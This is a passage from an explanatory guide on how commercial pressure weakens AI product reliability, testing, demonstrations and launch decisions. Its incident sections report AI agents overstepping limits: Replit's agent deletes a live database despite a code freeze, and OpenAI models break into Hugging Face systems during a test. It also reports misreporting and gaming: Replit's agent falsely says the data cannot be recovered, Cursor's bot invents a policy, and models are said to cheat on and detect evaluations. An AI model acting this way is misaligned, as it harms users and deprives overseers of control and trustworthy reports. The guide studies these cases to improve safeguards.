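| Correct changes | 900 | 900 |
| Admitted failures | 80 | 10 |
| Hidden failures | 20 | 90 |
| Reported completion rate | 92% | 99% |
| Cost to customers | $3,400 | $13,550 |

B costs customers four times as much as A, but its reported completion rate is seven percentage points higher and it needs fewer staff to take over failed tasks. A corporate buyer who tries 20 changes has an 82% chance of seeing no reported failures with B, compared with 19% with A.

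B's advantage should shrink as customers arrive at hotels with no room for them, but their complaints may come months after the team has chosen between the two designs. An audit is faster. If staff check 200 changes that each assistant reported as complete against the hotels' records, they should find about four errors from A and 18 from B.

A product can also report failure too readily. If the assistant asked staff to check every minor uncertainty, they would have more requests than they could handle, and customers would wait for someone to confirm changes that had already gone through. Engineers at Uber faced a much more dangerous version of this problem when deciding how readily a self-driving car should brake.

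### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the failure from the car's sensor data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is unusually detailed for a public account of an automated system failing.

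The car was a Volvo XC90 that ran driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, a laser sensor, picked her up as an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary |
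| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary, and a moment later travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; there was no longer room to steer around it, and a one-second suppression of braking began |
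| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the software started a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in time, but its software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object after each change, with no history of moving towards the car's lane. The engineers had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers.

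Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or by increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe. Uber told the Board that it had added the pause because falsely detected emergencies could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

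Removing the pause alone would not have been enough. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at the full 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20. But with the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph or more.

The Volvo's factory safety system might have prevented the crash. It could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact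 speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Both forms of automatic braking were held back, so only the operator could prevent the crash. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards it. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the remaining operator.

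The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency when supervising automation. It attributed these three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The Board also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

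Uber therefore handled failures mainly by handing control to a person, and the alarm gave that person a fifth of a second's warning. When the company resumed testing nine months later, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on, removed the pause and put two operators in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't prove the pause had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

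### The ride for Uber's chief executive

The Board's statement of probable cause does not include commercial pressure or a demonstration, and the evidence for those comes from the press. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* summarises a New York Times report that Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, had planned to ride in one of the cars in April 2018. He had considered closing the programme when he took over, so its staff badly wanted the ride to go well. Their cars were struggling to meet a goal of 13 miles per operator intervention, while Waymo had reported more than 5,500 in California.

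*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a November 2018 commentary on a Business Insider investigation, describes an order to give Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi a smoother ride with no more than one obvious mistake. The commentary is fairly sympathetic to the engineers. Passengers won't use a car that constantly brakes for nothing, and braking hard for false alarms is dangerous when other drivers follow too closely. An alert operator could also have compensated for the change.

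Uber had a reason to limit hard braking. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former operator Ryan Kelley recalled a day in December 2017 when the car braked hard for anything walking on a pavement. After three hours, Kelley had a pounding head and tunnel vision. The same article reports that engineers had "completely disabled" hard braking before the crash, citing safety reasons. The Board's account is more reliable and describes a narrower change, in which the software could still brake at up to about 0.7 g if that would prevent a collision.

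Uber's leaders disputed the press accounts. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, the publication's investigation relied on half a dozen people who worked for Uber at the time of the crash, and its reporters checked their accounts against emails and internal documents. Khosrowshahi told staff that the article was not "a true reflection" of the self-driving unit, but acknowledged that Uber had made serious mistakes.

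The evidence of commercial pressure is strongest for Uber's removal of the second operator. Uber told the Board that having one operator per car let it increase the number of test vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles a pair of drivers could log, and that one driver emailed the head of the unit with concerns. Uber said the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to keep the car safe, but the wish for more testing is still on record as a reason for the change.

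The evidence about braking is less conclusive. The team could have chosen the one-second pause to reduce injuries from false alarms or to impress the chief executive. The press interviews make it plausible that the demonstration put pressure on the team, but they don't rule out the reason Uber gave the Board.

### Replit's deleted database

Software agents also fail without anyone attacking them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 92 such failures, 87 of which did real harm. It includes the case of Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent.

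In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had been building an application on Replit for nine days. The agent ignored a code freeze, an instruction to make no changes. SaaStr, Lemkin's organisation, counted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles in the database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. The engineer Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the available options. A customer who believed the agent could have abandoned recoverable data.

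Much of the coverage quoted the agent's account of its failure, which is poor evidence of what happened because it came from the same model that got the rollback wrong. Tom's Hardware reproduces output stating that the agent had "destroyed months of work", although the project was nine days old, and that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When a customer asks whether their data is recoverable, the product should query the backup system and report the result instead of relying on the model's answer.

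The main missing safeguard was a separation between the development and live databases. The agent had direct access to the live database while it worked, and the code freeze was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of the databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode, in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any.

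Replit had to pay for engineering work and extra databases to separate the test database from the live one, and it accepted a slightly more complicated product. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a single shared database made changes simpler. With two, every change to the structure of the test database has to reach the live one safely. Replit automated this step so that customers, many of whom cannot program, would have little to do. It began rolling out the separation within days of the deletion, which suggests that the work was already well advanced or wasn't very large.

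Commercial pressure is plausible here because Replit sells its product largely on simplicity. In a discussion on the company's forum, *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, one participant said separate databases were among the things non-technical users ask about most, so customers wanted that safeguard too. But there is no public evidence that a manager postponed it to launch sooner or attract more users. Replit may instead have underestimated how often an agent would ignore an instruction.

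### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching from one computer to another logged them out. Creative Collaboration's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) reports that a developer wrote to the company and got a reply from "Sam", a support bot, saying this was expected behaviour under a new policy. The policy didn't exist. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* attributes the logouts to a bug in how Cursor managed sessions.

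Cursor thus had two failures, and the second hid the first. The customer had reported a bug, and the bot answered that it was a company rule. A support team that counted answered emails would have counted this one as a success, and the engineers would not have learned about the bug.

Labelling the bot as a bot would have cost almost nothing. It also needed a check that any policy it described matched one the company had published, and a handover to a person when there was no match. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 2,000 support emails a week and 4% of them match no published policy. If staff paid $40 an hour spend ten minutes on each of those 80 emails, the work takes about 13 hours a week and costs roughly $2,300 a month, the revenue from 115 subscriptions at $20.

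No published account establishes that Cursor left out the check to save on support staff, though that is an obvious commercial reason to let a bot answer emails unsupervised. Fortune reported that the story spread quickly among developers, that some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell acknowledged the error on Reddit. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences in public and could easily leave. Hotel guests facing a cancellation fee that a bot had invented would be much less likely to find each other.

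### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can use fault injection to test how the product handles failures before real ones occur. This means deliberately causing faults in a test copy of the product and observing the result. For the travel assistant, the reviewer can make a simulated hotel system return errors, late replies, empty results and confirmations for the wrong booking. Empty results are especially important to test because SaaStr traced the Replit deletion to the agent's response to empty database queries. The reviewer then compares what the assistant told the customer with what the simulated hotel recorded. If 300 injected faults produce no false reports of success, the true rate of false reports for faults of that kind is probably below 1%.

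A reviewer can also test the product by cutting off a tool halfway through a task. For example, the reviewer might disconnect the hotel system just after the assistant requests a new room, then reconnect it a minute later. The customer should end up with one room and one charge, and the assistant should not say the booking is confirmed until it has looked up the result.

The reviewer should also request impossible things, such as a room in a hotel that has closed or an explanation of a baggage policy that the company never had. The second request tests for the mistake that Cursor's bot made. The reviewer should mix these with similar requests that the assistant can fulfil, because otherwise a product could pass by refusing everything.

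The reviewer times a handover from when the fault occurs until a person has enough information to act. Starting at the alarm would hide any delay between the fault and the alarm, which is the kind that mattered in Tempe. The reviewer should run the test at a bad time, such as a Sunday evening when storms have cancelled flights. If one customer in ten waits more than an hour, the handover is no use to any of those customers whose plane leaves in 40 minutes.

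People who approve the assistant's actions need testing too. The Board cited research finding that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. A reviewer can slip a few wrong cancellations into the approval queue and count how many the staff catch.

Finally, the reviewer should delete the test database and restore it from a backup, timing the work and counting the records that come back. A rehearsal can expose details that people might miss in a crisis. For example, Replit's documentation now states that a rollback leaves databases unchanged unless the customer chooses to include them, and that live databases need a separate procedure. After restoring a scheduled backup, a customer needs help from Replit's support staff to recover the data it replaced. The backup's age also matters. If the travel company backs up its database at 3 a.m. and loses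 it at 9 p.m., even a perfect restore will be missing 18 hours of bookings.

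## Demonstrating the product accurately

Most people who buy or fund a product see a demonstration of it, never the results of fault tests, which take days. The demonstration might be a two-minute video in which the travel assistant moves a family's hotel booking, a live session in a client's meeting room, or a ride like the one Uber's staff were preparing for their chief executive. Even a genuine demonstration can show very little about how often the product works.

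### What one success proves

The presenter chooses the task, the conditions and, in a video, the take. If an assistant completes a complicated booking change half the time, a team that films five attempts has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of at least one good take. If the assistant succeeded only one time in five, the chance would still be 67% with five attempts and 99% with 20, and viewers would see much the same video.

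The five takes would be far more informative if the team showed all of them, because an assistant that works half the time has only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. Strong claims require many more attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%, and it takes about 150 in a row to support a claim of 98%.

Presenters also tend to choose short tasks. If each step works 98% of the time, steps fail independently, and one failed step ruins the task, the assistant will finish a five-step task 90% of the time but a 20-step task only 67% of the time. If it noticed every failed step and could safely retry it once with the same chance of success, it would finish the 20-step task 99% of the time. To match that without retries, each step would have to work 99.95% of the time. Good failure handling can therefore improve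 results on a long task more than a slightly better model would, but viewers won't see it in a demonstration where nothing goes wrong.

### How models perform when they have to repeat a success

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. One of their two benchmarks simulates airline customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds, which are close to the travel assistant's work.

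Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most coped well with the tool failures and format changes, but some were sensitive to harmless rewording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". A presenter who rehearses one sentence therefore avoids a source of failure that real customers will reintroduce by wording their requests differently. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on the other benchmark, which involves web research and handling files. The customer service results come from only 26 tasks and one way of building the agent, and developers have released stronger models since.

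Google researchers tested consistency on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on every repeated attempt (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

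The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average (range 80.5% to 92.4%). All five solved every variant at least once in four tries, so they were capable but inconsistent.

The gap would have been larger if the errors were random. Four attempts at each of four variants make 16 answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would pass only 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, so a presenter can spend a week learning which tasks are safe and then perform only those, without a mistake, in a live demonstration with no editing.

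These scores are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results matter more for an assistant that reads photographs of tickets than for one that only handles text.

### An unchecked answer in Google's Bard advertisement

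In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a short clip of it suggesting what to tell a nine-year-old about the James Webb Space Telescope. One suggestion wrongly credited the telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope had taken in 2004. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on the day the error became news.

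A quick search would have caught the mistake, and the clip did not require a live or unpredictable answer. Google's spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was "kicking off this week" with outside testers. So Google published the advertisement at about the same time as it began that testing. Gil Luria, a software analyst, blamed a rush to catch up with Microsoft, which had just shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology. His explanation is plausible, but he did not work at Google.

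The $100 billion is a poor measure of what the error cost. On the same day, Google held an event that disappointed investors because it did not explain how or when the company would add Bard to its search engine. Investors were reacting both to the wrong answer and to Google's slowness, and nobody can tell from one day's share price how much each mattered. A manager could have concluded from that day either that Google needed more checking or that it needed to launch faster.

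### Undisclosed prompts in the Gemini video

Google's next prominent demonstration, a six-minute video in December 2023, had a different fault. It appeared to show Gemini, Google's new model, watching a person's hands and chatting about what it saw. Google's staff had in fact given the model still images and typed prompts, not live video or voice, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

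Some of the prompts also contained help that viewers did not see. Staff typed out the rules of a game in which Gemini gives clues about a country and the person points to it on a map, and they gave examples of a right and a wrong answer. In the video, Gemini seems to invent the game itself. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's own account of the prompts, also reports that when Gemini was shown a picture of a fist, it described someone knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after staff showed it all three hand positions together and added the hint "it's a game".

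Google did disclose some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye notes that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout". The description underneath mentioned reduced delays and shortened answers and linked to an account of how Google made the video, but viewers had to click "more" to see it. Fortune (2023) reported that Google's Sissie Hsiao told a conference the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. Her defence addresses whether Google faked the answers, but not the complaint that viewers could not tell what Gemini had been answering.

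BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation for US advertisers, asked whether the video accurately depicted Gemini's performance and speed (*Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video*, 2024). Google agreed to remove the video from search results and leave it viewable beside the explanation. The organisation did not rule on whether the video was misleading, and its inquiry ended nine months after the launch, when the video had already had most of its promotional effect.

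In August 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over "Active Listening", a marketing service they described as AI-powered. The firms must pay $930,000 in total to settle allegations that they deceived customers by falsely claiming to offer the service. The alleged fault is more basic than Google's, because Gemini did produce the answers in Google's video.

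### How a promise becomes a deadline

Apple advertised a more capable, personalised version of its assistant Siri before it was ready. It showed the new features at its developer conference in June 2024 and promoted them in advertisements when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September. In March 2025 it postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle a class action alleging false advertising and unfair competition.

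The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, and pays up to $95 per device (Aljets, *Claim Form Open*, 2026). Buyers have until 21 December 2026 to claim (AppleInsider, *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features*, 2026). Because Apple settled, no court has decided whether the advertising was false. Tsai doubts that $25 would console someone who bought an $800 phone for features that never arrived.

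Apple chose to delay, but many companies in its position would be tempted to ship. A public promise raises C, the cost of delay in the inequality from the first section, without making the engineering any easier. A company that postpones after making one also faces disappointed customers, refunds and perhaps a lawsuit.

Suppose the travel company announces at a trade fair that its assistant will handle cancellations in 12 weeks. The team plans eight weeks to build the feature, then four weeks for failure handling and testing. Building takes 30% longer than planned, as is common in software. If the date can't move, the time for failure handling and testing shrinks to about a week and a half, a cut of 60%. The team could drop part of the feature instead, but the trade fair audience has already seen it in the video. That audience never saw the undo function, so nobody outside the company will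 ask why it's missing.

The Apple settlement does not fully correct this incentive. It makes promising a feature and then delaying it expensive, but a company that ships a weak version on time may avoid such a claim, unless the version is so weak that the advertisement is still false. It is safer to advertise later. The travel company could show cancellations at the fair as a prototype without giving a date, and announce the date once the feature passes its failure tests.

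### Why companies show unfinished products

Early demonstrations are useful, and banning them would do harm. One genuine success is good evidence that a task is possible, which is often what an investor in a new company needs to know. A prototype that works half the time may well deserve funding, as long as the investor knows how often it fails. Showing a rough version to ten corporate travel managers might also reveal that they want to approve cancellations by email, before engineers spend weeks building something else.

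Audiences expect some polish too. A member of the team behind Google's video explains in *Gemini Multimodal Launch* that it had to introduce a wide audience to a new and complex idea, a model that works with images and audio as well as text. Google told the BBC that it wanted to inspire developers. Few people would watch an assistant load for 40 seconds, so cutting the wait is reasonable if the video shows how much time was cut. Viewers need to know this because speed is part of what people are buying in a product they talk to.

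A typed hint is harder to excuse because it changes what viewers believe the product can do. The travel company can test any edit by asking whether a customer who copied what they saw on screen would get roughly the same result.

### A disclosure standard

The travel company could publish five facts with every demonstration, whether the audience is customers, investors or its own executives. The figures in these examples are invented.

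| Fact to disclose | Example for a video of a hotel change |
|---|---|
| Live or edited | "Edited. We removed 70 seconds of waiting, and typed the requests you hear." |
| Number of attempts | "This was our third attempt. The first two failed." |
| Human help | "We told the assistant which of the customer's two bookings to change." |
| Failure rate | "The assistant failed 14 of 200 changes, and reported five of those as successful." |
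| Features not yet built | "The refund screen is a mock-up. We have no release date for it." |

The failure rate takes the most work to measure. The team should draw the 200 changes at random from real requests before it knows how the assistant will do on them, and keep the customers' own wording. Staff then compare each result with the hotel's records, since the assistant's own count would miss the silent failures. With 14 failures in 200, the true failure rate is probably between about 4% and 11%, so the company shouldn't advertise a 93% success rate as exact. It should also name the version it tested and repeat the test after a major update.

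The disclosures should appear on screen, next to what they qualify. Google's fullest explanation was accurate and public on the day of the launch, but people who watched only the video missed it. A caption reading "still images and typed prompts" would have fitted in the space used for "Sequences shortened throughout".

An honest video may look worse than a competitor's, so the sales team has a reason to resist the standard. A corporate client can reduce that disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same five facts, or by testing the products on its own tasks. For example, it could take thirty requests its travellers made last month and run each one three times on a test copy of the booking system. This would take an afternoon and reveal more than any of the suppliers' videos.

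## Testing the product and deciding whether to launch

Thirty requests can help a corporate client choose a supplier, but the travel company needs far more evidence before it gives its assistant to every customer. It often has to collect that evidence in the last few weeks before a launch date it has already announced. Following a fixed order of steps makes it harder to skip one. The company writes down what the product must achieve, tests it, lets outsiders test it, and gives one named person the power to refuse the launch. If that person approves, the company releases the product to a small share of customers first and keeps a rehearsed way to withdraw it.

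### Criteria before results

A launch criterion should include a number and a consequence, such as "The assistant wrongly confirms fewer than 1 in 1,000 cancellations. If we can't show this, we launch without cancellations." The consequence makes it easier to say no, because nobody has to choose between the whole product and no product.

As with the sycophancy test, the team should agree on the limit before it sees any results. Suppose it waits, and the test finds 2.6% when the team would have set a limit of 2%. Someone will argue that the test was unusually harsh. They may be right, but nobody would have looked at the test so closely if the result had been 1.4%.

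OpenAI has written criteria of this kind for severe risks. Its Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which required the company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI both wrote the framework and judged the model, so this check on launches works only if the company is willing to reach an inconvenient conclusion, as it was in this case.

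### What a clean test proves

If a product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a product that fails once in 1,000 trials on average, the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

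The table shows how quickly the work grows if a person spends six minutes checking each trial and works 40 hours a week.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Checking time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 hours |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 weeks |
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 weeks |

Running the trials takes much less time than checking them. If each simulated conversation lasts five minutes and the company can run 100 at once, it will finish 3,000 in two and a half hours. Software can check whether a confirmed cancellation appears in the simulated hotel's records, which would reduce the 7.5 weeks of checking to almost nothing. Software is much worse at judging whether the assistant explained the cancellation fee fairly. The time a test takes therefore depends heavily on what the team is testing for.

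A rule that allows no failures can reject a good product. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has a tenth of the failure rate the criterion allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the team allows one failure, it needs about 4,750 trials to support the same claim, but the chance of wrongly rejecting this assistant falls to 8%. A team under pressure to launch therefore has a legitimate reason to ask for the larger test.

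A team has no good excuse for repeating a test until the product passes. A product that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If the team runs the test ten times, making only trivial changes between attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 40%. It is reasonable to fix a fault and test again, but the team should use new test cases and report every attempt.

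The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 trials are 300 scripts run ten times each, and the assistant nearly always gives the same result for the same script, the evidence is closer to 300 trials than to 3,000. Running more trials in English also won't show how the assistant handles a complaint in Portuguese.

### Less time for testers

Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups "just days" to test its newest models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A person who knew about the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

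That is a direct claim about commercial motive from someone close to the work, although the person is anonymous. Windows Central also describes an earlier report that the safety team had little time to test GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and that the company sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch," one source said. Like any announced date, the invitations made a delay more embarrassing, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result, because companies have to book parties in advance.

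OpenAI replied that it had tested its models and reduced their catastrophic risks, and that automating some of its tests had let it shorten the process. Automation does save time on tests that already exist. Once someone has discovered by hand that a model can do something dangerous, software can check the next model for the same ability in hours. The six months of testing for GPT-4 are therefore not a fair standard for every later model.

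But testing software can only repeat questions that somebody has thought of. One person familiar with GPT-4's evaluation said that testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months after they started. A test of a few days would probably have missed these if the testers needed that time to explore an unfamiliar model, but a later team could have been much faster if the first team was mostly waiting for someone to build the right test. The length of a test is weak evidence of its quality unless readers also know the number of trials, the hours experts spent exploring the model and the share of serious faults found only after launch. A company that believes its shorter tests are just as good could publish these figures.

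In July 2026, Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported a similar complaint from outside testers, some of whom said they were getting days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Such a cap can weaken a test as much as a deadline does. As a hypothetical example, suppose the cap is 20 requests a minute, five groups share it equally, and testing an agent on one long task takes 50 requests. Each group could then complete one trial every 12.5 minutes, so 3,000 trials would take 26 days. In five days, a group could complete only 576 trials. Even if none failed, the group could conclude only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 190.

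Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the nonprofit evaluator METR, said that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. The rule of three works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as with a customer. If the model is more careful when it detects a test, testers may learn little about its behaviour in ordinary use, even from a million trials without a failure.

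Developers also decide whether outsiders can test their models. "You have to stay on their good side," said Chan, who thinks this leads to the short windows and limited access. Anthropic has since given some outside evaluators employee-like access. The travel company could avoid much of the problem by signing a contract that guarantees testers three weeks with a test copy of the assistant and the same pay whatever they find, and that has them report directly to the person who decides on the launch.

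### Launches without a system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card (Google calls these model cards). In July 2023 the company had signed commitments at the White House to publish such a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises to the G7 countries that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

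A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, the report had still not appeared. Google did not answer their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given earlier versions of Gemini to the British institute. OpenAI had also published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks after releasing the tool.

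A late card doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor. Google may well have finished them and then put the launch ahead of writing the card, which would fit the theory that companies neglect work nobody rewards. But for weeks, customers had to decide whether to use the model without it. A travel company choosing a model in early April had Google's claims about benchmark scores but no equivalent account of the model's weaknesses.

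Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, concluded that companies that could not keep such basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly". The missing cards support his complaint about transparency better than his conclusion about speed. A company could test a model for months and still fail to publish its card, and even one that published on time could have released the model too early. The simplest remedy is to make the finished card a launch criterion, which gives the team a reason to write it.

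### Someone who can refuse

Bad test results don't stop a launch unless somebody has the authority to act on them. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, experienced testers told OpenAI that the model felt wrong, but the company gave more weight to favourable user data and released the update.

The travel company should name one person, such as its head of customer protection, whose pay does not depend on the launch date or on growth, and require that person's signature before launch. If the rule only lets them object, the product can launch because they were too busy to respond. The chief executive may overrule them, but only in writing and with reasons. The team should give them the test results at least a week before the planned date, because someone who receives 200 pages the evening before a launch has no real choice about whether to sign.

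A committee can do the same job if its members have enough time and information. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has final approval over the company's safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article on a resignation from the company. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback in training AI, joined the committee in September 2026. A committee with this authority can still be weak in practice if it sees products only after the company has committed to launching them.

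For the most capable models, a safety check just before release may come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, accordingly sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The travel company has a milder version of the same problem, since a tester can cancel a real guest's booking if the test copy connects to real hotels.

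### Releasing in stages and taking the product back

In a staged rollout, the company gives the product to a small group and expands access only if the product meets further criteria. The company can set the stages by risk as well as by number of users. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 by approving access customer by customer because of security concerns.

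Starting with a small release is much safer than launching to everyone, because tests can miss rare errors. Suppose the assistant handles 10 million requests a month and makes a particular error once in 10,000. A test of 3,000 trials has only a 26% chance of revealing the error. If the company gives the assistant to 1% of customers for a month, the error should occur about ten times in 100,000 requests, compared with 1,000 times in a full launch. These are silent failures, so the company will learn from the ten cases only if it logs them and somebody checks the bookings.

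Commercial pressure can shorten the stages of a launch just as it shortens tests. A team that sees no complaints in the first three days will want to move from 1% of users to everyone. But complaints about bookings can take months to arrive, so their absence this early means little. The company should set a minimum length for each stage and a number of bookings that staff must check.

A rollback plan should include the result that triggers it, such as three false confirmations in a day, and let the engineer on duty act without asking permission at any hour. The team also has to keep the previous version running and make sure it can read bookings that the new version has changed. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its sycophantic update, and the earlier version had a milder form of the same fault. A team would find such problems sooner by rehearsing the rollback and testing the old version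 against the new criteria.

Going back to the old software doesn't restore the hotel rooms customers have lost, so the plan needs a way to find affected customers in the logs, contact them and pay for what they lost. Some releases can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using that version.

### Learning from failures in real use

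OpenAI argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that real use reveals problems no laboratory test would find. People ask unfamiliar questions, mix languages, continue a conversation for weeks and combine the product with tools the developer has never seen.

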